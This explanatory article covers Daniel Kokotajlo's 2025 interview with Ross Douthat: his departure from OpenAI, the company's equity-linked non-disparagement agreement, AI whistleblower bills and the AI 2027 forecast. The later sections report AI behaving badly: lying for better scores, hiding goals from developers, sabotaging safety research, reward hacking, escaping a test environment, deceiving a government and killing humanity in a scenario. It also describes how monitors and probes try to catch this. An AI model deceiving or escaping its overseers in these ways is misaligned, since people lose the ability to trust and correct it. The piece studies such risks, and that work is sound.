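# Daniel Kokotajlo's 2025 interview with Ross Douthat: leaving OpenAI and the AI 2027 forecast

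## Who Kokotajlo is and what he told Douthat about leaving OpenAI

Daniel Kokotajlo is a researcher who forecasts the course of artificial intelligence (AI). He worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, from 2022 until he resigned in April 2024. On 15 May 2025, the New York Times released a 59-minute conversation between him and Ross Douthat, one of its opinion columnists, on Douthat's podcast "Interesting Times". The episode is titled *An Interview With the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). The newspaper titled the edited transcript "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination", with the line "Losing your job may be the best-case scenario" beneath it.

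Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo about "AI 2027", a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors had published six weeks earlier, and his questions mostly follow its order. He starts with jobs, programmers' first, then asks where the new wealth would come from and moves on to robot plumbers and an arms race between the United States and China. About nineteen minutes in, they discuss why people cannot easily tell an honest AI from one that is pretending. They then turn to the scenario's two endings, one in which the AIs kill everyone and one in which people survive amid plenty, which raises the question of who would be in charge. Apart from a sentence in Douthat's introduction, Kokotajlo's former employer, OpenAI, comes up only at this point, after about half an hour. The rest of the interview covers Douthat's doubts about AI mistakes, machine consciousness and how much intelligence alone can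 achieve, as well as what human life would be for if nobody had to work. In the spoken introduction, which the edited transcript leaves out, Douthat says he suspects "more limits on AI's capacities" than the scenario assumes.

The two men use a few technical terms without explaining them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people can do. OpenAI has described it in more than one way, including as systems "generally smarter than humans", as TIME noted in 2024. Superintelligence is AI that is better than the best humans at every intellectual task. Misalignment is a gap between the goals an AI pursues and the goals its developers meant to give it.

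Kokotajlo says in his forum profile, *Daniel Kokotajlo*, that he was a doctoral student in philosophy who left to work at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, then at OpenAI. According to the Wikipedia article *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, he posted a forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like", on the AI Alignment Forum on 6 August 2021. The article quotes the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose, who later wrote that a number of Kokotajlo's predictions "proved prescient". OpenAI hired him in 2022 as a governance researcher and asked him to forecast AI progress. After leaving, he co-founded the AI Futures Project, the Berkeley nonprofit that published AI 2027, and is its executive director.

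### The reasons he gives

Kokotajlo explains his departure in two short exchanges. In the first, Douthat suggests that Kokotajlo quit because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly in a scenario like AI 2027, and Kokotajlo answers, "That's right." Kokotajlo had used that wording himself in April 2024, when he told his team by email that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence, according to Roose's New York Times report of June 2024, which The New Zealand Herald reprinted.

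A few minutes later, Kokotajlo brings up his departure again without being asked. He says he left partly because he does not think OpenAI is "dispositionally on track to make the right decisions" about two risks. One is loss of control, because people may build superintelligence before they know how to make it do what they want. The other is that even if people can control a superintelligence perfectly, by default very few of them will. At present, he says, that would be the chief executive of the company that built it, and he expects the White House to demand a say later.

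Kokotajlo uses "dispositionally" to judge the company's character, meaning how it would make hard choices, but he gives Douthat no incident, date or name in support. He also shifts from "the company" to "we" when he says that "we're not on track" to control superintelligence. That complaint is at least partly about the state of the science, and it would apply to any laboratory. "Part of why" suggests that he had further reasons, which Douthat does not pursue.

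### What changed his mind, and when

He gave reporters more detail in 2024. In a statement to Vox, quoted by The Decoder, he said he joined "with substantial hope" that OpenAI would behave more responsibly as it got closer to AGI, and then "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership". He told Fortune, for Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), about a plan "that we had as of 2022" for AI companies to study the long-term risks of AGI and commit in advance to what they would do when a model crossed a dangerous threshold. Legislators could then use the results as a template. When OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI, in August 2024, he called its stance "in some sense" a betrayal of that plan. He had already left by then, so the bill cannot have been a reason for leaving, but his reaction shows what he had expected of the company.

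The earliest episode Kokotajlo has described dates from 2022, when OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint "deployment safety board" that was supposed to review new models before release. He told Roose that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India without the board's approval, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased. When the board found out, he said, it did nothing to stop a wider release. He had heard part of this from others. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, denied the account and said the tests in India had not used any OpenAI model.

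In June 2024, readers had only hearsay against a company's flat denial. Later reporting supported Kokotajlo's account. According to an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, failed to tell his board. In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation in which Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time of the test, said that it "just was kind of completely ignored". Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the passage in *OpenAI #16* (2026). Madhyamam reports that Microsoft later confirmed it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India.

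Kokotajlo says that in 2023 he told Altman the company should "pivot to safety", meaning it should spend more of its time and resources guarding against AI's risks and less on racing to build better models. He told Roose that Altman claimed to agree but that nothing much changed. Kokotajlo is the only source for this exchange.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman. According to Lawfare, the directors said they did not trust him to be candid with them about safety. He returned within days, and three directors who focused on AGI safety lost their seats. "That sort of sealed the deal," Kokotajlo told Goldman. He had started to consider leaving before the crisis and regretted not leaving then. He believed that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had been "consolidating power" since the crisis, but conceded that he had no access to what went on behind the scenes.

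Kokotajlo told Goldman in August 2024 that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained, with the others "sort of individually giving up". Goldman names eight who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike had left before them. Together they had led the "superalignment" team, OpenAI's group for controlling superintelligent AI. These departures support Kokotajlo's claim that safety researchers were leaving, but his figures are less certain, because he gave them four months after his own exit and they depend on whom he counted as a safety researcher. He could only suspect that the others shared his reasons, and he said that some of the superalignment staff had moved to similar work elsewhere in the company.

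Leike's public reason was that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to New Yorker reporting quoted by Zvi, OpenAI had promised the superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, but four people who worked on the team or closely with it said the real share was one to two per cent. The researchers also believed that OpenAI kept the better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes.

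An OpenAI spokesperson gave Goldman a general statement, almost identical to one another reporter had received in June, saying the company was proud of its record of building capable and safe AI. The spokesperson did not dispute the count. OpenAI could point to an anonymous hotline for employees' concerns, a new safety and security committee, and the appointment to its board of Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security. Some prominent researchers thought the worry was misplaced. Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun held in 2024 that AGI was decades away, in which case a smaller AGI safety staff would matter much less. Kokotajlo believed OpenAI was "fairly close" to building AGI.

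### What he says AI leaders expect

Between the two exchanges about his departure, Douthat asks whether the people driving the AI race hope for the best case or expect a power struggle that ends with one of them as world dictator. Kokotajlo warns against taking their words at face value and says, "I don't know what they really think." He vouches only that people at the highest level of these companies have spent years discussing the dangers of AI escaping control and of AI making somebody a dictator.

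When pressed, he goes further and says he thinks AI leaders are "definitely" expecting the human race to be superseded. He then describes an outcome milder than extinction, in which superintelligences run everything while people "sit back and sip margaritas" and live off the wealth that robots create. He calls that idea extremely common, but says the idea of merging human minds with machines, which Altman wrote about in a 2017 blog post called "The Merge", is not particularly common. Douthat suggests that some in the field would accept the end of humanity so long as a superintelligence went on to colonise the galaxy, and Kokotajlo says only that there are "definitely people who think that". These are one former employee's impressions of the people he used to work among, and he gives no names or numbers. They also seem to conflict with his statement just before that he does not know what these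 people think.

Kokotajlo supports the talk of dictatorship by referring Douthat to emails that came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Musk co-founded. In his summary, Sutskever, Altman, Brockman and Musk were arguing over who would control the company, and "at least the claim was" that they had founded it to prevent an AGI dictatorship under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

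Sutskever sent the main email to Musk and Altman on 20 September 2017, on behalf of himself and Brockman, under the subject line "Honest Thoughts". OpenAI (2024) published it in a rebuttal of Musk, and *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, from the newsletter Internal Tech Emails, reprints it from the court record. The two men write that OpenAI's goal is "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They go on: "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we."

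But they were mainly criticizing Musk. The founders were negotiating over a for-profit company in which, by OpenAI's account, he demanded majority equity and the job of chief executive. Sutskever and Brockman told him that this gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that it made no sense to fear one dictator while creating the conditions for another. Musk answered that he had had enough. The letter supports Kokotajlo's claim that the founders discussed the danger among themselves. It is weaker evidence of why they started OpenAI, because Sutskever and Brockman wrote it nearly two years later, during a quarrel.

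Earlier emails come closer to that. On 25 May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He does not mention Hassabis or dictatorship. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes a 2016 message in which Musk complained of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Kokotajlo tells Douthat that the founders had been discussing "this whole dictatorship possibility" for a decade or so, which fits their fear of Google, though the phrase "AGI dictatorship" appears in these emails only in 2017. Musk's suit went to trial in 2026, and on 18 May a jury found for OpenAI, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) describes the founding in much the same way, as a response to the fear that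 one technology giant would monopolise the most powerful AI.

In the 2017 letter, Altman's co-founders also told him they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" If people who had worked with him for almost two years could not tell what motivated him, Kokotajlo's reluctance to guess at people's motives seems sensible.

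### The limits on what he could say

Confidentiality agreements may partly explain why Kokotajlo was vague with Douthat. He signed them when OpenAI hired him, and according to The Decoder, they still limited what he could say after he left. He could criticise the company but not reveal its secrets, which may be why he cited court records when Douthat asked what executives believe. Outsiders cannot judge how much he was holding back or whether it would strengthen his case.

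Kokotajlo was also not a neutral witness about OpenAI. He had joined other former employees in a court brief that accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit roots, and he had signed an open letter against its planned restructuring, as Fortune reported. Douthat mentions that the New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, but he does not mention the brief or the letter.

When he left OpenAI, Kokotajlo refused to sign a further agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company. In the interview, neither man mentions this agreement or the equity Kokotajlo risked by refusing to sign it. Douthat also does not ask how other forecasters and critics had received AI 2027.

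## How OpenAI's exit agreement worked and why Kokotajlo refused it

Public knowledge of the exit agreement comes from documents that former employees gave the news site Vox in May 2024 and from what Kokotajlo has said outside the Douthat interview. He gave his fullest account on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in the episode *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, released in April 2025 on the same day as AI 2027.

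### What departing employees had to sign

OpenAI, like many start-ups, paid its staff largely in equity, or shares in the company. Employees earn, or "vest", the shares on a schedule in their contracts, and they tend to assume that vested shares are theirs for good. OpenAI was worth about $80 billion in May 2024, so someone who had worked there for a few years could hold shares worth millions of dollars. Because OpenAI was a private company, its shares did not trade on a stock market, and holders who wanted cash had to wait for a "tender offer", when OpenAI let current and former employees sell.

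People who left OpenAI received papers that included a general release, in which the signer gives up legal claims against the company. Vox obtained the accompanying letter, which told anyone with vested equity to sign "within 60 days in order to retain such Units". Units were OpenAI's form of shares.

Kelsey Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that the papers also contained an agreement never to criticise OpenAI after leaving, and that even admitting the agreement existed would breach it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity. When Patel calls this a lifetime "non-disclosure" agreement, Kokotajlo corrects him to say it was a non-disparagement agreement. It covered even criticism that revealed no secrets.

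In return for a signature, OpenAI let departing employees keep equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo told Patel that non-disparagement agreements are fairly common in the technology industry, but that companies more often offer a bonus for signing one. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

OpenAI also gave departing employees little time to decide. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the termination papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to go through them, a company representative replied that the employee had to sign within seven days. Another employee asked for two more weeks and was warned that not signing "could impact your equity", but was also assured that "we're just doing things by the book".

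Most people gave in and signed. One man declined and went to a lawyer, and OpenAI then sent him new papers with a different threat, that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. He would still own his shares but have no obvious way to sell them. As Vox pointed out, OpenAI could do this and still say truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

OpenAI based its authority on the incorporation documents of the holding company that manages its equity. Under these documents, former employees lost their vested equity if they did not sign a release within 60 days. The company could also reduce the equity of anyone it had fired to zero, and it had complete discretion over who could sell in a tender offer.

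### Why so few people knew

Signers promised to keep the agreement itself secret, so only people who refused to sign could describe it openly, and very few refused. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI in this way kept even many current employees from realising that they would face the agreement when they left. Outsiders could not tell whether former employees were silent because they had no complaints or because they had signed. For example, when Jan Leike quit in May 2024, his first public statement was just "I resigned."

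Users were also confused in another LessWrong discussion, which began before Piper's report. A user called simeon_c suggested that funders of AI safety work might compensate Kokotajlo for what he had probably lost by not signing, and others tried to work out what that was. One knew that companies normally offer extra severance for signing an exit agreement, and so assumed he meant unvested shares, which people usually lose simply by quitting. The same commenter later added a correction, saying that OpenAI's terms were "unusually brutal" and that the threat to equity was indeed tied to signing.

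Some people who signed did not know what they had agreed to. Kokotajlo told Patel that several friends signed on their last day without reading everything. He remembers the warning about equity being at the top of the papers and the ban on criticism coming a couple of pages later.

### How he decided

In the same LessWrong discussion, Kokotajlo estimated that the equity was worth "at least" 85% of his family's net worth, though he was unsure how to value it. He confirmed that this meant the family had $15 left for every $85 he gave up. Patel puts the equity's value at $2 million or more. By those figures, the family would have had about $350,000 left, but both figures are rough.

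Kokotajlo and his wife discussed whether to sign, consulted friends and got legal advice. He says the decision was not a foregone conclusion. They took very seriously the argument that he could sign and criticise OpenAI anyway, because the company would never dare to sue him or take his shares. He imagines that many of his colleagues signed on that reasoning. He does not explain exactly why he didn't, but he says he was afraid throughout, above all of accidentally breaking the law and being sued, so signing an agreement he planned to break probably didn't appeal to him.

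Kokotajlo also didn't know whether OpenAI's terms were unusual. He expected "a little news story at some point" and some praise from people who worked on AI safety. Patel suggests that the threat looks like an obvious bluff in hindsight, since OpenAI would have to back down as soon as a journalist heard about it, but Kokotajlo did not see it that way in 2024.

Kokotajlo gave a simpler motive in comments on LessWrong that spring. He wanted to keep his ability to criticise the company, although he did not yet know what he would want to say and was "a bit scared of media attention". He also wrote that he did not know whether the sacrifice was worth it.

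A year later, he gave Patel another reason. He thought some kind of superintelligent transformation would probably come by the end of the decade, and he asked himself what he would rather have once it was over, "the extra money or…", without finishing the sentence. He added that his family was not poor and that the money made basically no difference to their well-being. He may have been more relaxed about the money because he knew by then how the affair had ended, but he had also told LessWrong in 2024 that the family was "doing fine".

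Scott Alexander, the blogger who helped write AI 2027, told Patel that people in AI struggle to win trust because their wealth depends on excitement about AI. He took Kokotajlo's attempt to give up millions as an "incredibly strong sign of honesty and competence". But if Kokotajlo thought money would soon matter little, then in his own view he was giving up less than the $2 million figure suggests, and his refusal is weaker evidence that he is selfless.

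His refusal is stronger evidence that he believes his own forecast. Someone who talked about superintelligence to get attention, while privately expecting an ordinary career and retirement, would have had a strong reason to sign. His forecast also gave him a reason to keep the shares, since equity in a leading AI company should become very valuable if AI develops as he expects. But refusing also had some professional value. One commenter on LessWrong argued that signing such an agreement should probably rule a person out of any leadership position in AI safety, and Kokotajlo went on to lead an organisation in that field. On balance, the choice is good evidence of sincerity, but it is not enough to support Alexander's word "competence", because a sincere forecaster can still be wrong.

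### How OpenAI backed down

After Piper's first report appeared on 17 May 2024, OpenAI told her that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper they understood this to be a change of policy. She asked OpenAI's spokesperson whether it was, and the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

The next day, Sam Altman acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He repeated that OpenAI had never used it, and said this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company, adding, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had caught it about a month earlier, which would have been around April 2024,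 when Kokotajlo resigned.

On 22 May, Vox published documents that made these apologies harder to accept. Kwon had signed the letter with the 60-day warning, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman had signed the incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023, that gave OpenAI its power over vested equity. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the documents without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not directly answer.

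Altman's signature shows that he approved the clauses. He may not have read them, since chief executives sign long documents that lawyers have drafted, so the evidence doesn't show that he lied. But even if he didn't read them, he approved a power over his employees' pay without finding out what it was. His other claim, that OpenAI never took anyone's vested equity, is consistent with everything Vox found. Most people signed the exit agreement, so the company had no need to carry out the threat.

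OpenAI then went further than Altman's first apology, saying it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from those they had already signed, unless the promise was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that a majority of past employees were released. Some still stayed quiet. In a comment under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, one former employee described being released and then noticing that they still had to keep the agreement's existence secret. They asked the company for permission to mention the agreement, and the company gave it.

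Kokotajlo told Patel he had not expected a huge uproar, or that OpenAI's employees would come out in support and make the company change its policies. He called it "kind of like a spiritual experience".

Kokotajlo almost certainly kept his equity. In 2024 he wrote about the equity "I gave up", and Piper reported that he had had to surrender it, so at the time he believed it was gone. But on 23 May OpenAI told former staff, in a message that Bloomberg reviewed, that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed the agreement. Kokotajlo never tells Patel outright that he still has the shares, but he does say that things worked out better than he expected, and he contrasts his own case with that of a colleague who "just actually lost it". When Vox published its second report, OpenAI had not yet promised to let people who refused to sign take part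 in tender offers.

The colleague was Leopold Aschenbrenner, another OpenAI researcher, who left shortly before Kokotajlo. As Kokotajlo understands it, Aschenbrenner had been at the company for less than a year and had no vested equity. OpenAI offered to let his shares vest if he signed, and he refused. Kokotajlo tells Patel that he is unsure of the details. If he is right, Aschenbrenner's refusal cost him more than Kokotajlo's did, because Aschenbrenner got nothing back, and OpenAI was in a better legal position, because it was offering him something he did not yet own. Kokotajlo assumes that this is why the company did not back down.

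Later hires would be less likely to end up in Aschenbrenner's position. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025), OpenAI cut the wait before new employees' equity begins to vest from twelve months to six in April 2025, and told staff in December that it was dropping the wait.

### Fear, money and the law

Patel asks Kokotajlo what the episode taught him about how people will behave when the stakes are higher. Kokotajlo says he was more afraid than he needed to be. He says money and the threat of a lawsuit are powerful motivators, and that they do get people in a company to work towards their leaders' vision. He also thinks legality matters a great deal to people like him, so he would like the law to let employees tell the government that their company is conducting a secret "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its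 own improvement. He thinks this permission would sway some people even without protection against retaliation.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other people who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The letter's complaint was that sweeping secrecy terms kept them from speaking out about the risks they saw. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they protect people who report illegal activity, and most of the dangers the signatories feared did not involve breaking the law.

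California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses part of this problem by protecting some employees of AI companies who disclose safety risks. But the risk must be "catastrophic", which means more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments also narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards.

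U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who had written to Altman the year before about OpenAI's agreements, introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025, the day Douthat's interview came out. Under the bill, employees could report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security without having to show that anyone had broken a law. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back, along with back pay and damages, according to his office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

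Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but want it to go further. To illustrate the gap, they cite a recent incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had foreseen the danger and warned a government body, they argue, it is unclear whether the law would have protected that person. They also point out that retaliation is hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her raising objections to a product launch. The company said the firing had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

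The federal bill has made little progress. wtfvote.us' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists the bill's referral to a Senate committee as the latest action and records no roll-call vote. In June 2026, Grassley and the Delaware Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same text, with contractors added, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues called the amendment the bill's best chance of reaching a vote. In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious proposals in Congress to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which would override stronger state laws.

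Grassley's bill comes close to what Kokotajlo asked for, since a secret intelligence explosion would be easy to describe as a danger to national security. It would do less to protect the freedom to criticise OpenAI publicly, which he risked his equity to keep. Grassley's office describes the bill as protecting people who make disclosures to the federal government, including Congress. A former employee who wants to criticise a company on a podcast would probably still need to have refused the kind of promise OpenAI asked for in 2024.

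## The path to superintelligence he described and Douthat's objections

Kokotajlo tells Douthat at the start that the scenario was one best guess about an uncertain future, and that his own guess has already moved to "more like 2028 instead of 2027". Later, after describing an arms race that might end in a first strike, he adds that the scenario is a forecast and "not a recommendation". *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) gives the same warning and says the aim was "predictive accuracy".

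### From AI agents to superintelligence

Kokotajlo's forecast begins with AI agents, which carry out whole tasks on their own. He compares an agent to a remote worker. Someone gives it a job, and half an hour later it has browsed the web, written and run some code, and come back with the result. Companies are building agents by making current systems bigger and training them for longer with reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a good score. He expects agents to be able to take over the work of software engineers in early 2027. In *AI 2027*, an agent with this ability, called a "superhuman coder", arrives in March of that year.

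Kokotajlo expects programming to be among the first jobs automated because AI companies are concentrating on it to speed up their own research. He agrees with Douthat that most other jobs would then be safe for about 18 months.

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In March 2027 it runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, which the scenario equates to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. OpenBrain improves its algorithms only four times as fast as it would without AI, because someone still has to decide which experiments are worth trying and the company has limited computing power to run them. By September a new model, Agent-4, is also better than any human at choosing experiments, and algorithms improve about 50 times as fast as they would without AI.

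Those multipliers overstate the speed of AI progress overall. AI 2027 attributes about half of normal progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate. So in June 2027, when algorithms improve ten times as fast as normal, overall progress is only about five times as fast.

AI 2027 has superintelligence arriving in December 2027, nine months after the superhuman coder. That fits Kokotajlo's statement to Douthat that the change could take "a year or possibly less". But the authors thought it plausible that AI would improve up to five times slower or faster than they describe, so a year could become five years or about ten weeks. Kokotajlo says in the interview that things could go faster or slower, but a listener would not guess that he meant a range that wide.

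### Jobs and the race with China

Douthat asks why mass unemployment would make society richer. Kokotajlo answers that employers replace a worker with AI because it does the job better, faster and more cheaply. Costs and prices fall across the economy, and output booms.

In the past, people who lost their jobs this way moved into work that nobody had automated yet. Kokotajlo thinks AGI would prevent that, because it could do the new jobs too. He makes this argument in the audio, but readers of the newspaper's edited transcript might credit it to Douthat, because the paragraph that begins "When you have A.G.I." follows Douthat's question and has no speaker's name. Kokotajlo expects the unemployed to protest until companies and governments "buy them off with handouts".

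AI 2027 is less absolute about jobs. In 2028 the superintelligences have designs for new factories but few robots to build them, so displaced workers take on the work for "eye-popping salaries". Kokotajlo later told Luisa Rodriguez, on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that these workers could be unskilled people taking instructions from a superintelligence through their phones. His argument to Douthat therefore holds only once robots can match people at physical work.

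Building those robots quickly would require governments to waive many rules. Kokotajlo asks Douthat to imagine a president whose superintelligences promise to transform the economy in one year if he waives the regulations, or in ten if he keeps them. If America held back and China did not, he says, China would within a year or so have better products, drones that could defeat the US Air Force, and perhaps weapons that could shoot down American nuclear missiles. He thinks the president would agree to special economic zones with "zero red tape".

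In *AI 2027*, these zones open in 2028, and by then the AIs are increasing the fear used to justify them. OpenBrain's superintelligence, Agent-5, convinces the US military that China is building terrifying weapons, while in Beijing the Chinese AIs make the same argument about the US.

Kokotajlo's account of the president's temptation is persuasive, but it does not explain why the two countries would not make a deal. He gave Rodriguez an answer based on the war games his team ran while researching the scenario. In probably most of them, the players wanted some sort of agreement but did not trust each other to keep it, since either side could hide a data centre. The race in his forecast thus depends partly on the technical problem of checking what a rival's chips are doing, and he wants much more money spent on solving it.

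### How an AI could learn the wrong goals

Kokotajlo bases his argument about misalignment on the fact that developers train AI systems rather than writing goals into them line by line. He tells Douthat that an AI probably has no "goal slot" inside it. Any goals it has develop from its internal circuitry in response to training.

In the scenario, OpenBrain wants its AI to follow rules, including honesty at all times, and to do as it is told within those rules. The company grades its AIs on how impressive their research is and adds some honesty training. But nobody can look inside an AI to see whether it believes what it says, so OpenBrain can penalise only the lies it catches. An AI that gets away with a flattering lie scores better than one that admits a failure, and training strengthens whatever produced the score. The AI instead ends up pursuing success in research, cooperation with its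 own copies and the appearance of being good.

Kokotajlo compares the AI to a call-centre worker who seems to want to solve the caller's problem but may care more about avoiding blame, depending on how the worker's pay is set. An AI also has a reason to hide any gap between its apparent and actual goals, because developers who noticed it would retrain the AI. In AI 2027, when Agent-3 lies less after honesty training, OpenBrain cannot tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying.

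Evidence for the first half of this argument already existed in 2025. AI 2027 cites an OpenAI training run in which models cheated the grading system and wrote "let's hack" in their reasoning. Going from cheating on a test to plotting against humanity is a much bigger step. A call-centre worker who cares mostly about pay does not usually try to take over the company. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that an AI obsessed with its score on the current task would be less frightening, and easier to control, than one with long-term goals. In AI 2027, only Agent-4 starts to scheme, after much heavier training on long projects, and AI 2027 describes its account of Agent-4's motives as "best-guess speculation".

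The story in AI 2027 also depends on a change in how AIs reason. The models of 2025 worked through hard problems in written English, which people could read. In March 2027, OpenBrain replaces this with long strings of numbers that people cannot interpret. AI 2027 says that if AIs were still reasoning in mostly faithful English when they took over AI research, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would be "more optimistic".

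### The fork and the two endings

Kokotajlo tells Douthat that the story splits in the third quarter of 2027, when OpenBrain has fully automated its research. In *AI 2027*, the warning signs appear in September, but the decision that splits the story comes in October. Agent-3, which helps monitor Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 makes it better at some safety research, as if it had been using its intelligence to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal activity also suggest it is thinking about deception and takeover when it has no reason to, though neither finding is proof. OpenBrain's human safety researchers set out their concerns in a memo, which someone leaks to the New York Times, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind.

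In the first ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests, and over the next year officials come to rely on Agent-5's advice for almost everything. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace treaty that really serves their own interests. In mid-2030, when robots can run the economy without people, the AI that controls the robots kills almost everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones. Kokotajlo gives Douthat a much shorter version, in which the AIs wait until they have "enough hard power" and then "kill all the people".

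In the second ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain stops the copies of Agent-4 from sharing a memory, brings in several dozen outside researchers and questions isolated copies until their stories contradict each other. It then shuts Agent-4 down and builds a less capable model that reasons in readable English. Researchers use this model to find a training method that produces the goals they want. Superintelligence still arrives, in April 2028, but it obeys OpenBrain's leaders and the government.

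Douthat describes this happier future as one where the AIs in both countries stay aligned with the companies and governments running them, and Kokotajlo does not correct him. In the scenario, however, only the American AI is aligned. The Chinese AI deceives its government, secretly offering to betray the country in return for a share of the resources in space, and around 2030 the AIs help overthrow the Chinese Communist Party.

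The authors also do not consider the two endings equally plausible. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that they wrote the first by choosing whatever seemed most likely at each step. For the second, they assumed an acceptable outcome and looked for the smallest change to the story that might produce it. He said the second ending showed "humanity getting quite lucky".

### Who would control an obedient superintelligence

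Kokotajlo's second worry, which also contributed to his leaving OpenAI, is who would command a superintelligence that did obey people.

Kokotajlo explains the danger by comparing it to the "resource curse", in which countries with great mineral wealth tend to be badly governed. A ruler with oil depends less on the people he governs. Most dictators still need their people to some extent, because if they are too repressive, people flee, the economy shrinks and the country falls behind freer rivals. Kokotajlo says that, probably within ten years, practically all wealth and military power will come from superintelligences and their robots. This would remove the restraint on rulers, which he calls the "intelligence curse".

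Douthat expects an oligarchy of AI experts and Washington officials. Kokotajlo thinks it would be "a bit worse than that", because power would lie with whoever controlled the one to three "armies" of superintelligences, not with the experts.

Kokotajlo does not think this has to end democracy. In many countries, whoever commands the army rules, but in the United States the law limits what a commander can do with it. He suggests similar checks for AI, with a democratic process for choosing the AIs' goals and values, and a way for ordinary people, or at least Congress, to see what they are doing.

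The comparison is useful, but human soldiers can refuse to fire on their fellow citizens, a safeguard that AI armies might lack. *AI 2027* makes this point in its appendix on power grabs, arguing that once robots are stronger than human troops, it no longer matters what human soldiers are willing to fight for. It proposes training military AIs to refuse to take part in coups, which would replace the soldier's conscience with a trait that engineers had instilled and could perhaps remove.

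The hopeful ending of "AI 2027" falls short of what Kokotajlo recommends to Douthat. In it, a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials, including the president, controls the AIs. When an opposition candidate demands that Congress take over, the vice president replies that Congress is too slow, and goes on to win the election.

### Douthat's objections

Douthat pushes back most on how quickly superintelligence could change the physical world. A superintelligence might design a perfect robot plumber, he says, but someone would still need land, planning permission and supply chains to build the factories. He would bet on five to ten years between the design and large numbers of factories. Kokotajlo calls that "a reasonable take" but expects it to go substantially faster. Kokotajlo later points out that the United States turned car factories into bomber factories in a couple of years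 during the Second World War, and guesses that superintelligences could convert car factories to make robots in perhaps six months.

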